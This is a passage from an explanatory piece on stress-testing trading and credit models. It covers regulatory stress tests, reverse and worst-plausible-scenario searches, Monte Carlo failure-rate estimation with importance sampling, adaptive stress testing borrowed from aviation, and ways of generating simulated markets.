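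Normally the result also sets a bank's stress capital buffer, extra capital that grows with the projected losses, as Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026) explains. In 2026, however, the Fed left the existing buffers in place until 2027.

The Bank of England's most recent such test, the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test, covered seven banks, according to Moody's in *BoE addresses prudential and technology risks in financial system*. Unlike in the American test, the banks made the first projections with their own models, and the Bank of England then reviewed and adjusted those projections. Interest rates also rose in the British scenario instead of falling, with Bank Rate, the Bank of England's main interest rate, reaching 8% during the recession. A bank that earns more when rates fall could therefore do well in the Fed's scenario and badly in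 the British one.

### What the result takes for granted

These exercises test the balance sheet and assume the loss models are correct. If loan losses were 50% higher than the Fed projects, the 32 banks would lose another $312 billion before tax. That is about 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets, which is more than the 1.6-point fall in capital that the whole scenario produces.

An error of that size is plausible. American unemployment has reached 10% only three times since the Second World War, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. Consumer credit was very different in 1982–83, and government payments held down defaults in 2020, so any estimate of credit-card losses at 10% unemployment depends heavily on data from 2009.

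The models also affect the result in less obvious ways. Capital fell so little in 2026 partly because the banks had earned more interest income in 2025, and the Fed's models project higher income under stress when recent income has been strong. This assumes that a relation from a good year still holds in a terrible one, which may be right. Ten of the banks also have a projected credit-card loss rate of exactly 17.4%, probably because the Fed assigned many of them a common rate instead of estimating one from their own borrowers.

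The exercise assumes even more when applied to trading algorithms. The global market shock revalues the positions held on a single day and doesn't simulate the trades an algorithm would make as prices fall. A fund could hold harmless positions on 17 October but run a model that would have kept buying throughout the decline, and the test would not detect this.

The Fed published its stress-test models for public comment in 2025 and kept them largely unchanged for the 2026 test while it read the replies. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said waiting would let it correct "any deficiencies in our supervisory models", as Retail Banker International reports. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) made the new procedure final. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed will now invite comments every year on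 the scenarios and on material changes to the models.

The Fed approved the stress test reforms by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Michael Barr, who opposed the change, said the new test would lack credibility and no longer assess the largest banks' capital effectively. Outsiders can find errors only in models they can see, but a bank that knows the model can also shift its business towards loans whose risk the model underestimates.

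### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, the tester starts with a bad result and works back to events that would cause it. British banks have had to do this since 2010, starting from the point at which their business would no longer be viable. For a trading or credit model, the starting point is the failure criterion.

Suppose Model A keeps 60% of its capital in shares and the rest in cash. In an ordinary test, the owner chooses a fall in share prices and calculates the loss. In the reverse test, the owner starts with Model A's 10% loss limit and calculates how far shares must fall to breach it, which is about 17% within 20 trading days. Shares fell further than that in both October 2008 and March 2020, so such a fall is plausible.

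With a reverse test, nobody has to guess in advance which scenario is severe enough. People who write scenarios tend to choose events they expect to survive, and a reverse test requires them to look for events they wouldn't. But many different events can produce the same loss. Shares might fall 17% together, or a few large holdings might collapse while the rest of the market stays calm. Testers who list only the causes that come to mind can therefore miss important ones, just as they can when they choose scenarios directly.

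### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Thomas Breuer and colleagues (2009) replaced the list of chosen scenarios with a search. The tester sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer finds the scenario with the largest loss within that limit.

Let $r$ be a vector of changes in prices or economic variables, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual $r$ is:

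$$M(r)=\sqrt{(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)}$$

With one variable, this is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also takes account of correlations, so if shares and corporate bonds usually fall together, a day on which only shares fall hard gets a larger distance. The search is then

$$\max_{r:\;M(r)\le k} L(r)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $k$ is the limit.

For a portfolio with fixed holdings $w$, the loss is $L(r)=-w^\top r$. Take $\mu=0$, which is close enough for daily returns. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

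$$-w^\top r\;\le\;\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\;M(r)\;\le\;k\,\sigma_p$$

where $\sigma_p=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ is the standard deviation of the portfolio's value. The worst loss is exactly $k\sigma_p$, and it occurs at

$$r^*=-\frac{k}{\sigma_p}\,\Sigma w$$

Suppose a fund holds $30 million of corporate bonds, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, and $20 million of shares, with one of 2.5%. The correlation is 0.5. In dollars, the standard deviations are $0.3 million and $0.5 million, so

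$$\sigma_p=\sqrt{0.3^2+0.5^2+2(0.5)(0.3)(0.5)}=\sqrt{0.49}=0.7$$

With $k=3$, the worst loss is $2.1 million. Here is that scenario beside three that a person might have chosen:

| Scenario | Bonds | Shares | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fall, bonds don't move | 0% | −7.5% | 3.46 | $1.50m |
| Shares fall, bonds fall as much as they usually do on such a day | −1.5% | −7.5% | 3.00 | $1.95m |
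| Both fall by three standard deviations | −3.0% | −7.5% | 3.46 | $2.40m |
| Worst scenario for $k=3$ | −2.4% | −7.0% | 3.00 | $2.10m |

The top row looks natural, but it is both less plausible and less damaging than the worst scenario for $k=3$. Stress testers often make this mistake of shocking one variable and leaving the rest unchanged. The second row shows the standard fix, which sets the other variables to their expected values given the shocked ones.

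The same method works for a reverse stress test, in which the tester fixes the loss and minimises the distance to find the most plausible way to lose that much. In the example, a loss of $3.5 million lies at a distance of 5. If returns are normal, the fund should lose that much in a day about once in 14,000 years.

The main weakness of the method is that it relies on $\Sigma$, which the tester estimates from past data. If volatility doubles, the same $3.5 million loss lies at a distance of only 2.5, and the fund should expect to lose that much about once in 160 trading days. A tester worried about distribution shift therefore needs to repeat the search with a $\Sigma$ from a crisis, or with one she has deliberately made worse. Breuer and Imre Csiszár later generalized the method by searching over whole probability distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original, much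 as in Liang's formula for an adversary.

The $k$ needed to cover a given share of days also grows with the number of variables. If the variables are normally distributed, 99% of days fall within a distance of about 3 for two variables, but about 7 for 28, the number in the Fed's scenarios. A tester who sets $k$ by that probability could therefore more than double the worst loss by adding variables that have nothing to do with the portfolio.

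The Fed's new procedure includes a very small version of this search. The Fed will now apply two global market shocks each year and count, for each bank, the one that causes the larger loss. Breuer's method instead finds the largest loss across every scenario within the limit.

### Running Models A and B through a crisis

To test a model against a crisis scenario, the tester feeds the model the shocked inputs, lets it act, and applies the failure criterion to the result. However, the scenario leaves out most of the information the model needs.

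Model A needs daily figures for each company, while the Fed's scenario gives one number per quarter for the whole stock market. Two-thirds of the 58% fall happens in the first quarter, so the market is down about 39% by the end of it. The scenario doesn't specify how that fall is spread across days. Suppose the tester tries both an even fall over the quarter's 62 trading days and a crash in which the whole 39% fall happens in the first 20. The second path is extreme, but the S&P 500 lost 34% in 23 trading days in early 2020.

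The result also depends on what Model A does. Suppose it starts with 60% of its capital in shares and either stays there, buys the fall and moves to 80% after five days, or sells and moves to 20%. Its loss after 20 trading days, before trading costs, would be:

| Model A's behaviour | Even fall | Crash in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60% | 9.1% (passes) | 25.5% (fails) |
| Buys the fall | 11.2% (fails) | 30.8% (fails) |
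| Sells | 4.6% (passes) | 13.6% (fails) |

A calculation that holds positions fixed, as the global market shock does, would produce only something like the top row. The tester has to run the model's code day by day because the scenario changes the model's orders.

For a model that picks individual companies, replaying a real crisis is often better than inventing hundreds of price paths. Model A's data start in 2010, so they don't include the autumn of 2008, and that crisis can be used as a test. American regulators banned short selling of financial shares in September 2008, so the tester has to block any such order that Model A sends during the ban. She also has to estimate how much it would have cost to sell in a panic, because the recorded price was often available only for small trades.

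To test Model B, the tester rewrites old loan applications to reflect a recession, lowering some incomes, adding missed payments and moving some salaried applicants into irregular work. Model B then scores the rewritten applications and rejects more of them than usual. Suppose it approves 4,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 4.5%, or 180 defaults. It fails the test if there are more than 270.

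Because the recession is hypothetical, the tester has to assume how many of these borrowers would default, and that assumption can determine whether the model passes. In the Fed's scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points. If each point adds 0.4 percentage points to the default rate of otherwise similar borrowers, 268 of them default and Model B passes. If each point adds 0.5, 290 default and it fails. In the terms used earlier, the rewritten applications are covariate shift and the extra defaults are concept drift, and Model B can respond only to the covariate shift.

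The lender can't tell from its own records whether 0.4 or 0.5 is right, because the only sharp rise in unemployment they cover came with government support. It is therefore more honest to report that Model B fails in this recession if each added point of unemployment raises defaults by more than about 0.41 points. The lender can then look for evidence of whether the effect is that large, for example in older credit bureau records.

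### A few scenarios or many

The best argument for using a few chosen scenarios is that people can understand them. A board of directors can follow a scenario in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by almost a third, and can debate whether it is too mild. The board can also act on the result. In the Fed's scenario, for instance, First Citizens sets aside $14.5 billion for bad loans and has only $6.5 billion of income to cover it, so its managers know to examine its lending. A finding that a model fails in 3% of simulated years is harder to debate and to act on.

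When the Federal Reserve asked for comments on its proposed 2026 scenarios, it received five, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026). That is a small number for scenarios that apply to 32 of the country's largest banks, though the models and capital rules may well have drawn more debate.

One drawback of this method is that a chosen scenario has no probability attached. The Fed says its "severely adverse" scenario is not a forecast, and it gives no estimate of how often conditions that bad should occur. The scenario can also be milder than past crises on some measures. Its VIX peaks at 72, but the index closed at almost 83 on 16 March 2020. Because chosen scenarios are not a random sample, passing ten of them does not measure how often a model would fail.

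Chosen scenarios also miss the combinations that nobody chose, which seems to me the more serious objection for distribution shift.

 In the Fed's 2026 scenario interest rates fall, which raises the value of the bonds that banks hold and adds about $43 billion to their capital. A recession with rising rates would do the opposite. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds, while the Fed's severe scenarios of the preceding years had kept rates low. (The bank was not yet subject to the test, but its managers could have read the scenarios.)

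### The British debate on AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Some witnesses had warned the committee that AI trading systems could amplify herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident.

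The Bank's deputy governor replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI. She listed three pieces of work: scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of herding among AI trading agents. She did not promise the test the committee had asked for. Hillier was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

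The economic scenarios mostly cover AI's effects on borrowers and share prices. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank of England might add these scenarios to its bank stress tests, to capture a surge in defaults if AI destroys jobs and businesses. In July, the Bank estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

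In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the Bank was considering the committee's idea, with turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario. In such an exercise, the Bank examines how banks, funds and insurers affect one another in a crisis, instead of testing each alone. The story cites unnamed people, one of whom said that the Bank had not yet decided anything. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and is due to end in 2027.

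The Bank of England's definite plans for 2027 concern cyber attacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add a scenario about the most capable AI models to its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, to see how firms respond to incidents and restore payments, account access and other services. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks on firms' security, and has scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which the authorities practise handling several AI-related incidents at once. This fits the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which describes cyber and operational risks as an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability.

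Despite the shared label, these exercises test very different things:

| Exercise | What goes wrong in it | Does it test trading or credit models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scenarios for the economy | Job losses, business failures, falling share prices | No; if added to bank tests, they would use credit models to calculate losses |
| Herding simulations | AI agents make the same trades | Yes for trading agents, though not necessarily the ones firms use |
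| Current system-wide exercise | Global recession, lower AI valuations | No |
| Next system-wide exercise | Undecided; AI turmoil is an option | Possibly for trading, depending on the design |
| 2027 resilience test, CBEST and the December exercise | Cyber attacks and failed services | No |

The Bank of England could adapt its system-wide exercise to test trading models with few changes. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, the Bank described a market shock to about 50 firms, asked their staff how the firms would respond, and then ran a second round that took account of their combined actions. To test AI models, the Bank could send each firm a file of falling prices, have it run its trading models on the file, and collect the resulting orders. It would then estimate how far those orders would move prices and send the new prices back for another round. Each firm would see, for the first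 time, how other firms' models respond when its own starts to sell.

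## Designing a Monte Carlo test and reading its result

A tester who wants to know how often a model would fail needs a Monte Carlo-style test, because chosen scenarios can't show that rate. Much of the method comes from engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulators. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any input that makes the system fail, finding the likeliest such input, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third gives a failure rate, and it usually takes the most runs.

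### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to know how often Model A would fail if share prices became more volatile than in the data its developers fitted it to.

1. Freeze the model. The tester copies the exact version that will go live, and nobody changes it until the test ends.
2. Fix the failure criterion. For Model A, it is the loss of over 10% within 20 trading days.
3. Choose the range of shifts, for example volatility at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times its level in the fitting data. The unshifted case belongs in the test because Model A can fail through bad luck alone.
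4. Draw an input history. The generator produces 20 days of prices and volumes for every company at the chosen volatility.
5. Run the model through that history day by day, with its trading costs and limits. These include fees, the effect of its own orders on prices, and pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market.
6. Record failure or success, and save the random seed so that anyone can replay the run.
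7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a number of runs chosen in advance.
8. Report the failure rate and its interval for this size of shift, then move to the next size.

A tester who leaves out the costs will find too few failures, and one who leaves out the limits will probably find too many. Some models run their own Monte Carlo calculations, for instance to price options. Fries warns in *Stressed in Monte Carlo* that these calculations can give misleading results when the parameters are extreme. The tester should count such results as failures if they breach the criterion, because the firm would get the same wrong prices in a real crisis.

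The numbers are easier to check with the simplified Model A from the reverse stress test, which keeps 60% of its capital in shares and reaches its loss limit if they fall by about 16.7%. Suppose the generator's 20-day share returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5.4%, and the tester looks only at the last day. The model then fails when shares fall by more than 3.09 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.1%. If volatility doubles, the same fall is only about 1.5 standard deviations and has a probability of 6.1%. A test with 1,000 runs at each level might give:

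| Volatility | True failure rate | Failures in 1,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the fitting data | 0.1% | 1 | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0% | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 2 times | 6.1% | 61 | 5% to 8% |
| 3 times | 15.2% | 152 | 13% to 18% |

In a real test, the tester wouldn't know the values in the second column. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for any mismatch between the generator and a real market.

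### How many runs

A thousand runs are plenty for the bottom row of the table but too few for the top row, where the interval's upper end is about 200 times its lower end. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to measure.

The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. As with the five crises that Model A survived, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$ if the runs are independent and the true failure rate is $p$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher at 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

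$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 1%, this gives 299 runs. For 0.1%, it gives 2,995.

By the same formula, passing ten scenarios rules out only failure rates above about 26%, and only if the scenarios were drawn at random rather than chosen. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) averaged a trading agent's results over 100 simulated histories. That may be enough to compare its average returns with those of a simpler strategy, but 100 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

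A model needs to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If the firm demands 2,995 clean runs, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.01% passes about 74% of the time. If a run fails, the tester can't discard that batch and start again. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to show a rate below 1%, compared with 299 for a test that allows none, and the tester has to choose between the two before seeing any results.

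Estimating a small rate takes far more runs than showing that it lies below a limit. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For the relative standard error to be 10% when $p$ is 0.1%, $n$ has to be about 100,000. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and the precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. If one run of Model A takes a minute, 100,000 runs take 69 days on a single processor, and the tester has to repeat them for each size of shift.

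### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate for that change. In plain Monte Carlo, 999 out of every 1,000 runs of the simplified Model A end without a failure and add almost nothing to the estimate.

Let $z$ be the size of the fall in shares, in standard deviations, so the model fails when $z>3.09$. Instead of drawing $z$ from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, the tester draws it from one with a mean of 3.09. About half the runs now fail. To undo the change, she counts each failure at a weight equal to its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one:

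$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i:\;z_i>3.09}w(z_i),\qquad w(z)=\frac{\phi(z)}{\phi(z-3.09)}=e^{-3.09z+4.77}$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density. A run that fails at exactly 3.09 counts as 0.0085 of a failure, and one that fails at 4 counts as only 0.0005, because the new distribution over-represents it even more. Half the runs fail, and the average weight of a failed run is about 0.002, so the estimate averages 0.1%, the correct value. A lender can use the same kind of reweighting to predict losses on a new mix of applicants from old records.

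The saving comes from the lower variance. With $c=3.09$, the variance of one weighted draw, relative to $p^2$, is

$$\frac{e^{c^2}\,\Phi(-2c)}{p^2}-1\approx 3.5$$

compared with 999 for one plain draw. Dividing by $0.1^2$ gives the number of draws for a standard error of 10%, which is about 350 instead of 100,000.

A badly chosen shift can do worse than plain Monte Carlo, and the tester may not notice. Suppose she moves the mean to 6 because she thinks more severe falls make a tougher test. Nearly every run fails, but two-thirds of the true failure probability lies in falls between 3.09 and 3.4 standard deviations, where only about one draw in 350 lands. In over a third of such tests, no draw lands in that range, and the estimate in those tests averages only a third of the true rate. She would need about 21,000 draws to reduce the standard error to 10%.

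Missing one way of failing altogether is worse. If a model fails after a move of more than 3.09 standard deviations in either direction, as a fund that has sold options might, its true failure rate is 0.2%. In 350 draws, a tester who shifts the mean only towards falls has about a one-in-nine-million chance of seeing even one failure from a rise. She would report 0.1%, with a small standard error calculated from the same draws. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, also warns that speeding up the search for failures can make the probabilities misleading. A tester can protect against this by drawing a tenth of the runs from the original distribution and calculating the weights from the mixture, so that no run can count as more than ten. This stops a few draws from dominating the result, though a very rare failure could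 still go unseen.

Choosing the shift is harder for the full Model A, which runs on 20 days of prices for several hundred companies and changes its holdings during that time. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that existing methods don't scale to long sequences of decisions. Their algorithm learns a shift that depends on the current state. For Model A, it could lower prices most on the days when the model holds the most shares. On four test systems, the algorithm gave more accurate estimates than plain Monte Carlo and other importance samplers.

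DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes finding the region where failures are likely, sampling mostly from it, and then certifying the resulting probability. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), proposes an estimator whose error guarantee holds for a finite number of draws, whereas the usual intervals are approximations that work well only with enough draws. When each run takes a lot of computing time, the tester can also fit a faster statistical model to predict which inputs cause failures, and run the full simulation only where that model is uncertain or predicts failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach.

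### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest sequence of events that makes a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed it for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. In the simulator, a reinforcement-learning agent controls random elements such as how the pilots steer, and learns by trial and error which choices lead to a near-collision. At each step $t$ it receives a reward:

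$$R_t=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is how close the run came to failing, which lets the agent learn from runs that don't fail. The third line rewards the agent for choosing a likely disturbance $x_t$ in the current state $s_t$. Adding the log probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so among the paths that fail, the most likely one earns the most.

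The agent doesn't need access to the system's internal state. ACAS X came as a compiled program that hid this state, so Lee and colleagues let the agent choose only the simulator's random seeds. A fund could use the same method to test a trading model bought from a supplier.

A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft found 18 near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the one told to climb was by then the lower aircraft and climbed towards the other. A search of 100 encounters between three aircraft found 25 near-collisions. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same instruction because ACAS X coordinated them only in pairs. Its developers already knew of this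 fault and were working on it.

In ordinary simulation of a later prototype, about 0.017% of random encounters from the same statistical model ended in a near-collision. The 18 in 100 is about a thousand times higher and is not a failure rate.

For Model A, the agent would choose each day's share prices, and $d$ would be the gap between the lowest close and $45 million. This extends the reverse stress test to a model that trades during the scenario. The result depends on the probabilities the generator assigns to different price paths. If daily returns are independent and normal, the most likely way for shares to fall 16.7% in 20 days is a steady drop of about 0.9% a day. A single-day crash of that size would be less likely by a factor of about $e^{90}$, yet the S&P 500 fell 20% on 19 October 1987. A tester who relied on the normal distribution would therefore prepare Model A for a slow decline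 but not for a sudden crash.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the agent for making only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, did. A firm could run the new version of Model A against the old one to find losses that the update introduced. An overall failure rate could hide these losses if the update also fixed other problems.

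El-Awady (2021), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment*, applied the method to credit-card fraud. He built a simplified fraud detector from a set of business rules and a linear regression classifier that used past payment data. The agent played the fraudster and looked for the most likely way to defraud the system. According to Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, the fraudster holds a set of stolen cards and tries to maximise revenue. The agent found a path to successful fraud, which El-Awady traced to the limits of the classifier. He also discussed extra business rules that would block it.

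This shows that the method can find a weakness in a financial model and point to a repair, but the detector was much simpler than a real one. Lunghi and colleagues note that a real fraudster has to pay for stolen cards, that the detector compares each payment with the card's history, and that an investigator may block a card after the payment has gone through. An agent that ignores these limits will find attacks nobody could carry out. The search should respect such limits from the start, since Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *FraudBench* when they discarded impossible attacks only afterwards.

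### How aviation and driving do it

ACAS X gives a concrete standard for comparison. Its testers had a statistical model of how aircraft meet, built from a large body of radar data covering American airspace. They ran the new system and TCAS on large sets of simulated encounters and compared how often each led to a near-collision. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results, which come from the Federal Aviation Administration:

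| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

If every encounter counts equally, ACAS X had about 27,000 near-collisions in the largest set, so the standard error is about 0.6% of the near-collision rate. The adaptive search added examples of rare failures that the developers could study. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as TCAS's replacement in September 2018.

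*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the search to cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road. The summary of a proposed technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing. Virtual testing tools must themselves meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

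Finance could copy the frozen program, the large number of runs, the separate results for each set of encounters and the check on the simulator itself. Building the simulator is also technically possible. *Advances in Agentic AI* (2025) describes a full simulated market, with its own exchange, broker and data provider, in which researchers and compliance officers could examine trading algorithms under normal and extreme conditions. Its developers say the system cost more than its returns would justify in production, and they believe it still does.

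The harder problem is that markets are less predictable than airspace. Aircraft obey the same physics every year, and a tester can compare a simulated turn with a real one. A car maker can recreate a simulated near-miss on a test track, but nobody can stage a market crash to check a simulator. Radar also records huge numbers of separate aircraft encounters, while a fund has data on only a few crises.

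Other traders may well study Model A to profit from its mistakes, which other pilots don't do with ACAS X. One fund's forced sales can also push other funds into selling, whereas a near-collision over Texas doesn't make a collision over Ohio more likely. A failure rate for a single model in a simulated market leaves out both effects unless the other traders in the simulation react.

The definition of failure also differs. Everyone agrees that aircraft should not pass within 100 feet of each other, but an investor may accept some risk of a 10% loss in return for higher profits, so no standards body can set one acceptable failure rate for all trading models, as it might for a safety device. ACAS X is also one shared design that its users can spend years testing. Each fund, however, has its own model and may refit it every month, in which case a 69-day test would be out of date before it finished.

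### Common errors

Refitting the model between runs spoils the test. If the developers adjust Model A after each batch of simulated crashes, it gradually fits the generator more closely, and its falling failure rate measures that fit. A firm that refits its model every month can include the refitting in the test, but it has to freeze the refitting routine and run it inside each simulated history, as in a walk-forward test.

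*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) tested a frozen trading policy under order patterns outside its training range. The policy stayed profitable, but its bad outcomes became more spread out. Further training, with more practice on the scenarios where it did badly, produced a version that earned more on average with less variable results. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a fair test of the new version needs scenarios that weren't used in the extra training. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use from deliberately difficult scenarios also requires reweighting the results, as in importance sampling.

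Dependent draws make the interval too narrow. Suppose a tester takes 100 real market days as starting points and simulates 50 continuations from each. She has 5,000 runs, but those from the same day resemble one another. If the correlation between them is $\rho$ and each day has $m$ runs, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.2$, the 5,000 runs give only about as much information as 460 independent runs. *M3* (2026), which presents a simulator of stock-exchange orders, handles this correlation correctly by averaging the runs from each starting point before calculating the confidence bands across starting points.

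For Model B, one run is a whole quarter of 5,000 loans, not a single borrower, because the failure criterion applies to the quarter. If borrowers defaulted independently at the predicted 4%, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of about 14. The limit of 300 would then be seven standard deviations above the expected 200, and the model would almost never fail. The real danger is a recession that hits all the borrowers at once, so the simulation has to vary the economy from run to run.

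A Monte Carlo test that only shuffles past trades doesn't show how a model would trade in a different market. A tester might put Model A's 500 past trades in thousands of random orders. If each trade earns a fixed percentage of capital, every order ends with the same total return, and only the path to it changes. This can show how deep a temporary loss might have been if the bad trades had come together. Drawing the trades with replacement also varies the total, but no single trade can lose more than the worst one on record.

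If a tester averages failure rates over shifts that should be reported separately, the result depends heavily on the weights she chooses. In the earlier table, the four failure rates average about 6% if each level of volatility counts equally, but 0.5% if the levels have weights of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%. She has little evidence for choosing between these weights, because they depend on how often the future will differ from the past. Pooling the ACAS X results would have caused the same problem. The near-collision rate in the smallest encounter set was about 50 times that in the largest, and the pooled figure would have come almost entirely from the largest.

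## Generating the simulated markets and borrowers

The failure rate from a Monte Carlo-style test depends on the data generator as much as on the model being tested. The simplest generators rearrange real price histories, while the most complex simulate the traders whose orders set the prices.

### Reshuffled history

A block bootstrap cuts past data into stretches of consecutive days, draws some at random with replacement, and joins them into new histories. For Model A, the tester might build each 20-day run from two 10-day blocks, keeping all companies' returns for a given day together. This preserves the correlations between companies and, within each block, the tendency of volatile days to follow one another. She needs only the price history the firm already has.

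To produce a shift, the tester can draw blocks from crises more often, say a quarter of the time instead of a twentieth. Some joined histories will be worse than anything on record, since two consecutive blocks in which shares fall 20% each produce a 36% fall. But no single day can be worse than the worst day on record. If Model A fails only on histories that include days from March 2020, its failure rate mostly measures how often the tester draws that month.

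### Volatility models, regimes and copulas

A GARCH model can generate days that never happened. In its simplest form, each day's variance depends on the previous day's return and variance:

$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha r_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

If shares usually have a daily volatility of 1%, with $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.88$, a 5% fall raises the next day's volatility to about 1.8%, and half of the extra variance remains 34 trading days later. Multiplying $\omega$ by four doubles the usual volatility, and raising $\alpha$ makes the market react more strongly to each shock. Abboud and colleagues found that $\alpha$ rose by about a third during March 2020, so a tester should try changes at least that large.

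A few years of daily returns are enough to fit a GARCH model. If the random shocks are normally distributed, the model produces too few extreme days, so testers often draw the shocks from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. However, the model's volatility rises only after a large price move, so it can't reproduce a jump in volatility that comes before one, as might happen on the eve of an election.

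In a regime-switching model, the market moves at random between a few states, such as calm and crisis, each with its own volatility and correlations. Suppose a crisis starts on 0.5% of calm days and ends on 3% of crisis days. Crises then last 33 trading days on average and take up 14% of the time. If the tester doubles the chance of a crisis starting, that share rises to 25%. She can also add a state by hand, such as one in which shares and government bonds fall together for months. The switching rates are hard to estimate because the data contain few switches. With five crises in fifteen years, the 95% interval for the rate at which crises start runs from about a third of the estimate to 2.3 times it.

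A copula combines separate models of each company's returns into one joint distribution. The tester can use it to make share prices fall together more often without changing any company's own volatility. If two shares have a correlation of 0.5 under a Gaussian copula, then when one has a one-in-a-hundred bad day, the other has one too about 13% of the time. For one-in-a-thousand days this drops to about 5%, and it keeps dropping towards zero as the days get more extreme. Under a Student's t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 25%. A tester who uses the Gaussian copula will therefore generate too few crashes in which Model A's diversification fails.

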